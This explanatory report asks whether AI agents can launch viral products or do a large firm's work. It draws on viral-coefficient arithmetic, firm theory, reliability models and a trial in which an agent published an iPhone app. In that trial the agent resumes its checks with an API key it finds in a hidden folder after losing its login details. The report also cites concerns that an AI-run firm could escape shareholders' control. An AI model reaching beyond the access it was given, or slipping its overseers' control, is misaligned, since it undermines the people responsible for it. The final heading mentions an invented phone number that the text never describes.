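# Can AI agents build viral software products, and can they do the work of large firms?

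## The two claims and what would count as meeting them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. A language model on its own, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, only produces text. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes the command and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command. Agents now write, test and publish software, sometimes with very little help.

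People have made two large claims about AI agents. One is that agents can build a viral product, meaning a product whose users bring in enough new users for it to grow quickly without a matching increase in spending on promotion. The other is that agents can do the work of a large firm. Evidence for the first claim can be nearly worthless as evidence for the second, though it is easy to confuse the two and treat an app with a million users as a small step short of a company with ten thousand employees.

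The scaffold can greatly affect how well an agent performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an agent in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it under the standard set-up of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, and 99.9 per cent under a set-up that let the model keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Claims about what "an AI" can do therefore apply to a model and scaffold together, and either may be responsible for a failure.

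In this report, work is autonomous when people set the goal, step in only when the AI meets an obstacle, and record each time they do. Work is human-directed when AI writes most of the code but people choose the product, correct it and release it.

Suppose a person gives an agent an email account, a small budget and the instruction to launch a study app that people will want. The agent decides on a flashcard app for nursing students, writes it and submits it to an app store. The person steps in twice, once to pass an identity check and once to enter a card number, and records both. That run is autonomous with two manual interventions, meaning acts by a person without which the agent would not have continued. If a nurse has the idea for the app, asks an agent for a draft, finds the cards on drug doses confusing, sends the layout back three times and publishes the app herself, that is human-directed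 work. The agent wrote all the code in both cases, so the share of code written by AI can't be used to distinguish them.

### Tasks, projects, jobs, products and firms

A task is work that someone else has already defined, such as fixing a particular bug, translating a page or totaling a set of invoices. It takes skill, and a checker can often tell quickly whether the result is right. A project is a set of tasks that together produce one deliverable, such as a working booking site for a dental practice. It also requires planning and integration. Someone has to decide what to do first, notice that the calendar and the payment form don't match, and deliver a site that the client will accept.

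Unlike a task, a job continues over time, involves other people, and has no final deliverable. A bookkeeper at a building company deals with whatever arrives, remembers what a supplier promised in March, works out which of six requests can wait, and is still there when someone finds last year's error. AI can therefore take over many of a person's tasks without reaching the "do your job" threshold, the point at which it can take over the whole job.

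Launching a popular product also requires attracting strangers. A client or an employer has already agreed to look at the work, but the public can ignore it without consequence, so the maker has to guess what people will want and then get it in front of them. Some of the outcome is luck, and the quality of the code may have little effect on it.

Running a firm also requires coordinating many jobs and meeting obligations. A car maker designs, builds, sells and repairs cars, buys parts, pays its staff and taxes, and defends lawsuits, all at the same time. These activities depend on one another, and the firm has to keep them all going as employees leave and prices change.

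Completing a project requires doing tasks, but success at a higher level doesn't always require success at the ones below it. A popular product can be a single project that its maker never treated as a job, and many firms last for decades selling pipe fittings or payroll services that never spread from friend to friend. Success at a lower level doesn't guarantee success at a higher one either. Most software engineers who do their jobs well will never launch a popular product, and an agent could do thousands of tasks a day inside a company without being able to hold any one job there.

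### Wordle: a popular product without an organisation

Josh Wardle, a software engineer, made the word game Wordle for his partner. The player has six guesses at a five-letter word, and coloured tiles show how close each guess came. Wardle opened the game to the public in October 2021. It had 90 players on 1 November and more than 300,000 by 2 January 2022, according to The Independent's *Wordle creator overwhelmed by game's success*. The number of players therefore doubled roughly every five days for two months. Time reported that it passed 10 million during January, while Wardle was paying about $100 a month to keep the game online. He ran no advertisements, sent no notifications and offered no app.

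One engineer built Wordle, with some help. A 2013 prototype drew its answers at random from around 13,000 words, many of them so obscure that guessing was no fun. Wardle tried to trim the list with algorithms but disliked the result. He then wrote a small program that showed Shah the words one at a time so that she could mark the ones she knew, according to *Josh Wardle reflects on the unconventional road to Wordle's success* (McAloon, 2022), a report of a talk Wardle gave to game developers. A player came up with the grid of coloured squares that players used to post their results. She typed it out by hand in emoji, other players copied her, and Wardle then added it to the game.

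So popularity on that scale did not require an organisation. A viral app made by AI would be a remarkable result, and it would be evidence that AI could do what Wardle did: come up with an idea, judge what makes a puzzle pleasant, write working code, and notice what the players were doing. It would be little evidence that AI could replace a large firm, and no evidence that it could, for example, run procurement at a supermarket chain.

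The Wordle example has its own limits, because people choose it knowing that it succeeded. Nobody counts the word games that engineers made for their partners and that never got past 90 players, so the case shows that one person can be enough but not how often. Judging a product too early can also mislead. An observer who judged Wordle on 1 November, within weeks of its release, would have dismissed it. The same difficulty arises when an agent is tested on a real launch through an open-world evaluation, a long and messy task that the agent attempts once or a few times, usually in a real setting.

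As Wordle succeeded, Wardle did begin to face the kind of work a firm does. The Independent reported that he felt he owed it to the players to keep everything running, although the game was not his full-time job. Copies appeared that charged money or carried advertising, and he could not see himself doing the legal work to fight them. He told the developers at McAloon's conference that running a games business did not interest him. At the end of January 2022 he sold Wordle to the New York Times for low seven figures. "I am just one person," he wrote in a post that Global Voices quoted. The newspaper already had a games subscription with a million subscribers, so it had staff to do this kind of work.

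### Two published yardsticks

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind and then chief executive of Inflection AI, proposed a "modern Turing test". In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a human through text conversation. Suleyman would instead give an AI $100,000 and see whether it can turn the money into $1 million. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) lists the steps as devising an original product, drawing up an e-commerce plan, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale. A Bloomberg article from the same day adds that the system would find its manufacturer on a site like Alibaba and sell through Amazon or Walmart.com. Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years, by mid-2025.

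*Touring the Turing Test again* (2023), a post on the blog Language Log, quoted the Bloomberg passage and included the objection that many intelligent and capable people would refuse to enter such a contest or would do badly in it, and that specialists in other fields could just as well define capability as managing a lawsuit or running a psychology experiment. A reader, Kenny Easwaran, replied in the comments that the proposal was never a good measure of human-level intelligence. He argued that it is valuable because anything that can reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million will soon hold a great deal of wealth and power.

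The argument depends on the word "reliably". Another reader asked how many failed products the system may have for each hit. Ten attempts at $100,000 each cost $1 million, so a system that returned $1 million once and lost its whole stake the other nine times would only break even. Suleyman's test measures profit, which is separate from popularity, and Wordle fits it oddly. The game cost about $100 a month to host and earned nothing from its players, but it sold for at least a million dollars.

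The best-known measure of whether AI can do the work of firms comes from OpenAI. Its leaders presented a scale of five levels to employees at an all-hands meeting in July 2024, and a spokesperson confirmed this to the press. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* first reported this on 11 July, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gave the short definitions from the company's document.

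| Level | Name | Definition in the document | Further detail in Bloomberg's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Where OpenAI placed its own systems at the time |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problems, solved as well as by a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Several days of actions on a user's behalf |
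| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that comes up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The most advanced level |

The definition of Level 5 is short and specifies no organisation size, time period or test. It could apply to a bakery with three staff or a car maker with a hundred thousand. OpenAI considered the scale a work in progress. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, observed that OpenAI's scale does not include artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's stated aim. She added that a rival scale from Google DeepMind, which rises from "emerging" to "superhuman", has no level for the work of an organisation.

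Another gap, as Axios noted, is that neither scale refers to AI that acts on its own initiative without human direction. This criticism is a little unfair to the Agents level, because a system that works for several days on someone's behalf must make many decisions alone. But it is fair to the top level, because the wording of Level 5 would allow a human manager to approve every step.

Announcements about AGI do not settle the matter either. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition compares AI with human workers, so a system might meet it one occupation at a time and still be unable to run an organisation. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that future observers may see the model as the arrival of AGI. Business Standard noted that the launch materials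 do not formally claim this. The same article reports that Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps, a very small part of what an organisation does.

### Five questions for every case

Neither measure separates the AI's contribution from that of the people around it. Five questions help to make that separation, and they apply equally to an app built in a weekend and to a division of a bank.

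- Who chose the product? The answer is whoever decided what to make and for whom. If a person handed the agent a finished idea, the person chose.
- Who built it? Building includes testing and throwing out bad versions as well as writing code. Someone who sends back five drafts is one of the builders.
- Who found the users? Followers, press contacts and advertising money all count here. When somebody with a large audience posts a link, the audience is that person's contribution.
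- Who keeps it running? Servers fail, app stores change their rules, customers complain and intruders try the locks.
- Who answers for it? Customers, courts and tax offices need somebody to hold to account. An AI agent has no legal personality, so the answer is always a person or a company. What varies is how much that person has to do, from signing once to reading everything before it goes out.

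Wardle chose the idea for Wordle and built the game, with help from Shah and one inventive player. Players brought in other players. Wardle kept the game running and was responsible for it until the New York Times took over.

The claim about viral products is fully met if an agent chose a product, built it, found a large number of users and kept it running, while people only set the goal and cleared obstacles, recording each one they cleared. If the agent only built the product, the case supports a narrower claim, that AI makes programmers faster or lets people who cannot program release software.

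A large firm already has its products and most of its customers, so the harder questions are who keeps it running and who is accountable for it. Agents would have to do the work of many departments at once, for long enough to face the consequences of their bad decisions. A mistake in a tax return may cost nothing until an audit two years later, so a week-long trial would miss it.

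## How products spread and what firms do

### The viral coefficient

How far a product spreads from person to person depends mainly on its viral coefficient, K, the average number of new users each user brings in. K equals the average number of invitations a user sends multiplied by the share that people accept. If each user of a recipe app invites five friends and one in five accepts, K is 5 × 0.2 = 1. Any contact that might bring somebody in counts as an invitation, including a shared link or a screenshot.

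Epidemiologists use the same number for diseases and call it the reproduction rate. Watts and Peretti (2007), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, applied it to advertising and worked out how many people a campaign reaches when K is below 1. Suppose that N people start using a product because its maker found them, perhaps through an advertisement. Marketers call these people the seed. They bring in N × K others, who bring in N × K² more, and so on, which makes the total

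N + NK + NK² + NK³ + … = N / (1 − K)

If S is the total, multiplying every term by K gives the same series without its first term, N. So KS = S − N, which gives S = N / (1 − K).

With 1,000 first users and K = 0.5, later generations add 500, 250, 125 and so on, and the product ends up with 2,000 users. With K = 0.9 it ends up with 10,000, and with K = 0.99, 100,000. Getting people to share a product more readily therefore adds far more users when K is already close to 1. Raising K from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 500 users, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90,000.

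Watts and Peretti reported K for several campaigns that used software to track who forwarded a message to whom. A longer version of their article, written with Frumin, gives the counts for each generation. None of the tracked campaigns had a K consistently above 1. An appeal for the victims of Hurricane Katrina had the highest, 0.769, and grew from 7,064 people to 30,608. A campaign for Tide Coldwater, a laundry detergent, had a K of 0.041, but it reached about a million people, 33 times as many as the hurricane appeal, because Procter & Gamble started it with 960,954.

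When K is above 1, each generation is larger than the one before, and the sum above has no limit. With K = 2, the tenth generation after 1,000 first users would have just over a million people. K measures growth per generation, and a generation can last a day or a month. After 30 days, a product with K = 1.2 and one-day generations will have a generation 237 times the size of the first, while a product with K = 2 and month-long generations will have one only twice the size.

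No product can keep K above 1 forever, because it runs out of people. If K starts at 2, it falls to 1 once half of the potential users have the product, because half of the invitations then go to people who already have it. After that, each generation of new users is smaller than the last. If Wordle had kept growing at its pace of November and December 2021, it would have reached everyone on Earth before the end of March 2022. Users also get bored and leave, which K does not measure.

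Long chains of referral are rare. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* traced how people adopted things in seven online settings, including communication platforms, networked games and microblogs. In every setting, the vast majority of chains were small and ended within one step of the first adopter. Goel, one of the researchers, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Myth About Viral Marketing* that under 4 per cent of chains went more than one person beyond the first adopter. Later work on Twitter, described in the blog post *This is Viral*, found hundreds of viral events among more than a billion news stories, pictures and videos, or fewer than one item in a million. That figure probably understates the chances of a product whose maker is trying to spread it, because most people who post a picture are not trying to launch anything.

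*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, which analysed a billion events on Twitter, distinguishes between broadcast, where one source reaches a large audience at once, and growth through many generations of sharing. It found that popular items regularly grew by both. Watts and colleagues note that journalists described Burger King's "subservient chicken" website as purely viral, although a multi-million-dollar advertising budget had supported it. The number of users an AI-built app has therefore does not show whether the app is viral.

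### Music Lab: the same songs with different hits

A better product should have a higher K, since people are more likely to recommend it and their friends are more likely to accept. It is hard to measure how much of a product's success comes from its quality, because each product is released only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got round this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same market several times in parallel.

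They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them from one to five stars, and could download them. The website assigned each participant at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The website split this second group at random into eight "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in each world, and participants saw only the downloads from their own world.

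The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent condition. That share shows how much these participants liked the song when they chose alone, which is the kind of quality that matters for popularity.

They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, participants in the social influence condition saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, like a chart in an app store.

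In both versions, all eight worlds had a wider gap between popular and unpopular songs than the independent condition did. Which songs were popular also varied between worlds. The average difference in a song's market share between two worlds was larger than the difference between two random halves of the independent group, so ordinary variation between groups of listeners could not explain it. Both effects were stronger in the second version. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

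In the second version, songs at the top of the column were easier to find as well as visibly popular, so the experiment can't separate the effect of people following one another from the effect of people clicking on whatever was first. This matters little for software, because app stores also show which products are popular and list them first. The researchers named other limits, including that there were few songs and that participants could not talk to each other. They expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and press attention.

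Experts may fail to predict hits even when they are good judges of quality. Watts and colleagues describe a contest in which a room of specialists could not pick out which of 60 websites would get the most page views. They also say that people who have made one successful viral project can rarely repeat it.

A single launch is therefore a poor test of skill. Suppose that one maker in a hundred is skilled, that a skilled maker's product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a hit, and that everyone else's has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If a maker's only product becomes a hit, the probability that the maker is skilled rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, so the maker was still probably lucky rather than skilled. If the product fails, the probability hardly moves, because nearly all products fail whoever makes them. If an agent launches one app and attracts nobody, we learn almost nothing about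 its ability to make popular apps, although we may learn other things from its logs, such as whether the app worked.

Measuring K would give more information per launch than waiting for a hit. A tester could give each product 1,000 first users and count how many more people they bring in. The tester would still need several products, because K varies a lot between them. Watts and colleagues report on seven advertisements that the agency JWT placed on the Huffington Post in the same week, with tools that made them easy to share. K ranged from 0.51 to 0.97, and one advertisement brought in about three quarters of all the extra views.

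### Many attempts

An agent may not need to be good at predicting hits if it can make enough attempts. If each product has a probability p of becoming a hit, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail. If p is 1/10,000, a programmer who releases ten products in a career has a 0.1 per cent chance of a hit. With 1,000 products the chance is 9.5 per cent, with 10,000 it is 63 per cent, and with 30,000 it is 95 per cent.

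A group of agents might be able to write 10,000 apps, which no individual could do. If each app cost $20 in computing, all 10,000 would cost $200,000 and produce one hit on average, so the strategy would make money if a typical hit earned more than that. Lower production costs could therefore make the strategy profitable even if the apps were no better.

The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but 10,000 apps from copies of one model may have a lot in common. If 3,000 of them are habit trackers, those will tend to fail for the same reason, so the effective number of attempts is much smaller than 10,000.

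It also assumes that p stays the same when everyone else makes more attempts, which is unlikely because people have limited attention. Suppose the public has room for 100 hits a year and makers release a million products, so p averages 1 in 10,000. If every maker uses agents to release ten times as many products, ten million products will compete for the same 100 places, and p will fall to 1 in 100,000. Each maker will then be releasing ten times as many products for about the same chance of a hit as before. Makers who increase their output before the others do will have an advantage.

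*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in hiring. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, applicants send more of them, and employers have to work harder to find the right person. The paper predicts that platforms will respond by restoring some of the effort or expense, for instance by charging people to post on social media. An app store could do the same by charging a fee for each submission. At $100 per app, the 10,000 attempts above would cost another $1 million.

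More products could still mean more hits if the new ones serve people nobody served before, such as the nursing students in the earlier example. But most of those products would, by their nature, have small audiences.

### Why firms exist

A large firm depends more on coordinating the work of thousands of people than on producing new hits. Economists have long asked why this coordination requires a firm, since a furniture maker could in principle have no employees and instead pay a carpenter for each chair and a bookkeeper for each invoice.

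Ronald Coase explained why firms exist in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Using the market has costs, now called transaction costs. For each chair, a furniture maker has to find out what carpenters charge, negotiate with one of them, and agree a contract. An employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, so one contract replaces many. But organising people inside a firm is costly too, and managers make more mistakes as the firm grows. Coase concluded that a firm will expand until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

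Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz emphasized teamwork in a 1972 paper. When two people lift a heavy crate onto a lorry, the result is easy to see, but it is hard to tell how much each of them contributed. Either can ease off and let the other carry more. Paying each person for their own output doesn't work, so it helps to have somebody watch the team and decide who stays in it. That person could also ease off, so Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. On this view, the owner of a firm fills the monitor's role.

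In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership matters because no contract covers every situation. They defined owning an asset as having the right to decide what happens to it when something comes up that the contract doesn't cover. One of their examples is an insurance company's list of clients. A salesperson who owns the list can take the clients to another insurer, so has a strong reason to look after them. If the company owns the list, the salesperson has less reason to look after the clients, but the company has more reason to spend money on winning new ones. Who should own the list depends on whose effort matters more.

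AI agents could sharply reduce Coase's transaction costs, because they can search, negotiate and check that others have complied using text and a browser. Monitoring may also become easier, because the scaffold can record every command an agent gives, but someone still has to judge whether the agent's work was good.

Grossman and Hart's problem of incomplete contracts looks harder to remove. Shahidi and colleagues observe that a person instructing an agent cannot specify every unusual case it might meet. The agent therefore has to know when to act and when to ask. A firm that rents its model from another company also has an incomplete contract with that company. Shahidi and colleagues note that some agent providers train their own models while others adapt somebody else's, and that control over the models and the terms of access affects who can supply agents at all. A firm whose workers were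 all copies of a rented model would depend on the model's owner for its entire workforce.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down, and legal responsibility

Firms also have tacit knowledge, meaning things that people know how to do but have not written down and perhaps could not. A machinist can tell from the sound of a lathe that it is about to fail. An account manager knows which customer says "next week" but never follows through. An agent that has read every document in the company will still lack this knowledge unless it can learn it by doing the work.

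*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* models a trade-off that helps explain why tasks are grouped into jobs. A job's wage depends on the most expert task in it, so it is wasteful to have an expensive specialist do simple work as well. But when a firm divides the work between several people, each has to reconstruct what the previous one did. The model sets job boundaries where these two inefficiencies balance. It also predicts that automating part of a job splits the job up if the machine has standardised interfaces, but can broaden it if the machine needs somebody who knows the context. A payroll program that takes in a standard file is an example of the first, and an agent that needs a bookkeeper to explain what a supplier promised in March is closer to the second.

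A firm, unlike an AI agent, is also a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts, employ people and be sued, and it continues to exist when its founders leave. Shahidi and colleagues say it is contested who should pay when an agent causes harm. The law could hold the person who relied on the agent responsible if they were careless, or it could hold the developer or the company that deployed the agent responsible regardless of fault. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive extended the rules on defective products to software and its updates.

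Some laws could also keep people in particular roles. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, lists legal limits on automating jobs such as lawyer and judge as a possible bottleneck that the current model leaves out. Such limits can remain even after agents are able to do the work, such as drafting judgments. But complying with a legal requirement might take very little of anyone's time. If the law only requires a director to sign the annual accounts, agents could do all the work before that.

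### Reliability over many steps

Much of a firm's work is a long sequence of tasks in which one mistake spoils everything after it. Michael Kremer modelled this kind of production in 1993 and named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of each task together, so one task done very badly ruins the product however well people do the others.

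If a process needs 100 steps and each independently succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole process succeeds about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent that rarely fails at single tasks can therefore fail at most projects of this length.

Firms deal with this by checking work. Suppose a checker catches and fixes nine in ten errors. The chance that a step leaves an uncorrected error falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 90 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰). The table gives the results for other rates of checking and for a process ten times as long.

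| Errors caught and fixed | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

Catching nine errors in ten has the same effect as making the worker ten times more reliable, so an agent that often makes mistakes but notices them may do better on a long project than a more accurate agent that misses its mistakes. The checking has to be independent, because a second copy of the same model may miss an error for the same reason the first copy made it. It must also find errors while somebody can still fix them, as a software test does when it finds a bug within seconds.

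The arithmetic fits a single project better than a whole company, because most firms can absorb many small failures. A shop that loses one order in a hundred can apologize, refund the customer and stay in business. Some mistakes, such as paying a fraudster or breaching safety law, could ruin a firm, but only a small part of its work carries that risk. To estimate whether agents could run a firm, one would need to know how they perform on that part, which an average success rate does not show.

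Kremer's model also has a consequence for the people who remain when agents take over part of a process. David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), pointed out in 2015 that when automation makes some steps more reliable or cheaper, the remaining human steps become more valuable. Suppose a process has ten steps, and a person does the tenth with 80 per cent reliability. If the other nine are each 90 per cent reliable, raising hers to 90 per cent increases the success rate of the whole process by 3.9 percentage points. If machines have brought the other nine to 99 per cent, the same improvement adds 9.1 points, because errors elsewhere waste less of her work.

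### Firms made entirely of AI

One view is that agents will remove most of the costs of running a large organisation. The most detailed version is Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It describes a hypothetical company in which AI does all the work, including management, and it assumes that AI can already do basically anything a human can. Patel is 25 per cent confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

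Patel's main argument is that a firm could copy its best workers if they were AIs. Companies now spend years finding and training people, then lose what those people know when they leave. A copy of an AI engineer would have the same skills and tacit knowledge as the original, so the firm could pay for very deep training once and spread the cost over thousands of copies. It could also copy whole teams that have worked well together. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that because companies are made of people, who can't be copied, good ones don't reproduce themselves and take over the world.

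Google's chief executive cannot oversee some 200,000 employees, and learns about most of the company from summaries. Patel imagines replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive. Each copy would review work in detail and pass what it learned back to a central system. He expects this to make coordination inside firms so much easier that they grow much larger than they are now.

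Coase's theory does not settle whether he is right about size. Agents make it cheaper to deal with outsiders as well as to coordinate work internally, and the effect on a firm's size depends on how far each cost falls relative to the other. Shahidi and colleagues expect big shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they don't say that firms will grow. Suppose that arranging a piece of work costs a firm $400 internally and $500 through a contractor, so the firm does the work itself. If agents cut those costs to $100 and $50, the firm will use the contractor and become smaller, even though coordinating the work internally would cost a quarter of what it did before.

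Patel also says that every employee in such a firm would work only for the company's profits. Shahidi and colleagues treat finding out what the person giving the instructions wants, and making sure the agent acts on it, as the central problem in designing agents. Patel assumes this problem is solved. Copying makes a failure more serious, because if one agent misunderstands its instructions or falls for a particular kind of fraud, every copy will too, whereas 30,000 human managers are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day.

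Patel himself names two limits. However well a firm plans internally, it needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans were good, and a firm that grew too large could drift away from what its customers want. Shareholders would also find the firm harder to control, because the AI running it would have almost complete information about it while they would have no more than they do today.

### When some of the work stays with people

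Gans and Goldfarb start from the opposite assumption, that machines take over some tasks and people keep the rest. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), they adopt Kremer's idea that the qualities of tasks multiply, and add that a worker has a fixed amount of time. Someone who divides a 40-hour week equally between eight tasks spends five hours on each. If machines take over four, she has ten hours for each of the others and can do them better. Her remaining tasks also matter more, since the quality of the whole product depends on them. Her income can therefore rise as machines take over parts of her job.

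Automating one task therefore changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, so the firm can't decide task by task. It may automate nothing for some time while AI steadily improves, then automate several tasks together. Gans and Goldfarb argue that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI will overstate how many people lose their jobs, because those measures add up the risk to each task separately. They think it is better to examine which tasks are bottlenecks.

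*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result by considering the order of tasks. Suppose a clerk matches an invoice to an order, resolves any differences, and schedules the payment. If AI can do only the first and last steps, the clerk has to take over for the middle one and then hand the work back. Once AI can also resolve the differences, it can do the whole sequence. This last improvement is worth far more than the earlier ones, although it may be no larger technically. The paper connects this to what other economists have called the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology raises productivity only some time after firms begin to use it.

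A slow human step also limits the speed of the whole process. If people's work takes a tenth of the total time and agents do the rest instantly, the process becomes ten times faster. Better agents can't speed it up further unless they take over some of the work people still do.

Patel disagrees with Gans and Goldfarb partly because he describes firms after AI can do every task, and they describe firms before that. A firm in which agents do 95 per cent of the tasks still falls under Gans and Goldfarb's analysis, and it might employ many people in well-paid jobs. How closely it resembles Patel's firms depends on how the remaining human work grows with the size of the firm. A director can sign one set of accounts a year for a firm of almost any size, but if engineers have to read every code change before release, the firm can change its code only as fast as they can read.

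## Trials in which agents built and launched a product

Two groups have published accounts of AI agents launching a real product. In 2026 a team led from Princeton University had an agent put an app on Apple's App Store. In November 2025 the AI Village, a project in which several agents work together through a group chat, had its agents build a daily puzzle game and try to make it popular. Both trials were open-world evaluations with one long run each. A single run can show that something is possible, but not how often it would work.

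### What one long run can show

A benchmark gives an agent many tasks and marks the answers automatically. Each task has to be precise enough for a program to mark, and developers can train a model on any task of that kind. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that high scores can overstate what agents do in practice. Low scores can also understate it. An agent that can book a flight may fail because the website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. Benchmarks also rarely show what an agent could do with a large budget, because a team that can afford to spend $1,000 on one task can't spend it on each of several hundred.

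Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to distinguish open-world evaluations from benchmarks.

- Openness: whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms, as opposed to a sandbox, which is a sealed-off test environment.
- Complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- Number of tasks: whether there are few enough for researchers to examine each one closely.
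- Human intervention: whether people may help when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- Method of evaluation: whether researchers judge the run mainly by reading its logs, as opposed to averaging a score over many runs.

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts as this type. In Claude Plays Pokémon, a model made by the AI company Anthropic played a children's video game on a livestream. Kapoor and colleagues count it, even though it ran in a sandbox, because it was one very long task and people assessed it by studying what the model did. They describe ten evaluations of this type, dated between February 2025 and March 2026, that cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars.

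A single agent publishing an app is enough to show that agents can do it, even if that agent had an unusually large budget and some help. Kapoor and colleagues value such a result as an early warning, because what is possible today under favourable conditions may soon be cheap and common.

One success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that succeeds only one time in five could also produce it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent succeeds at least nine times in ten, researchers would need 29 successes in a row, because an agent with a 90 per cent success rate would achieve this less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). At $1,000 a run, the test would cost $29,000 if every run succeeded.

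Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers who can do more runs also report either the success rate for a given budget or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The formula for the chance of at least one hit also gives pass@k, with p as the chance of completing the task. An agent that succeeds one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Pass@10 may be the right measure for someone who publishes apps in bulk and can discard the failures, but a company running its payroll needs the first attempt to work. One impressive run is therefore better evidence that an agent can launch products than that it can run a firm.

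The method has other weaknesses. People are allowed to help, so it can be hard to tell how much the agent did by itself. The logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so nobody can be sure of finding everything important in them. Results can vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents, so a few runs can't rank models. Repeating a test a year later doesn't give a clean comparison either, because somebody may have described their solution online by then.

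### CRUX #1: an agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, to run open-world evaluations regularly. For the first one, they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it on the App Store.

The researchers kept the app simple because they were more interested in the publishing process than in the programming. A developer has to sign the app with certificates that identify its maker, prepare screenshots and a description, publish a privacy policy at a public web address and fill in compliance questionnaires. Apple's reviewers then examine the app and may reject it for technical or policy reasons. Earlier tests had shown that agents could write code, but few had examined whether they could complete a process like this that someone else controls.

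The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw. The researchers gave it full control of a virtual Mac, a Gmail account, an Apple developer account and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and can host simple web pages. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The published run was the first complete attempt, but the researchers had already done two dry runs, which stopped before submitting anything to Apple, and fixed the bugs they found.

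Before the run, the researchers told the agent that they were testing it and would judge it on how often it asked for help unnecessarily, but that it could freely hand off obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They reasoned that current models often recognise a test anyway, and that knowing about the test isn't enough to let an agent publish an app. They also worried that without these instructions the agent would avoid asking for help when it should.

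The agent took about 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy on GitHub, complete Apple's forms and submit the app for review. It then checked for a decision every five minutes. Apple raised no substantive objection and approved the app after ten days.

### The five interventions and the invented phone number

People stepped in five times. In the essay version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's rules or to their own set-up:

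- Apple stops software from clicking on sensitive dialogs, such as the one that approves a two-factor login, so a person had to do it.
- The agent had to ask the team to log in to the Apple developer account.
- OpenClaw crashed once, and someone restarted it.
- Apple requires a person to approve the release of an app, so the agent had to get the team's permission before publishing.

Kapoor and colleagues blame the agent for the fifth. During the long wait for Apple, the agent could not find the login details the team had given it earlier, so it asked for help. A team member suggested using the same details again. The agent searched its memory for them, then found a key that gives programs access to Apple's system, still in the hidden folder where it belonged, and used that to resume its checks. The researchers attribute this to poor memory management over a long task, since the agent knew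 how to get into the account once it looked in the right place.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute only one of the five problems to the agent, but they acknowledge that classifying the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call. If an agent is a model and its scaffold together, the crash was also a failure of the agent, and the count rises to two. Someone who wanted to leave an agent alone for ten days would care about all five problems, because any of them could have stopped the run.

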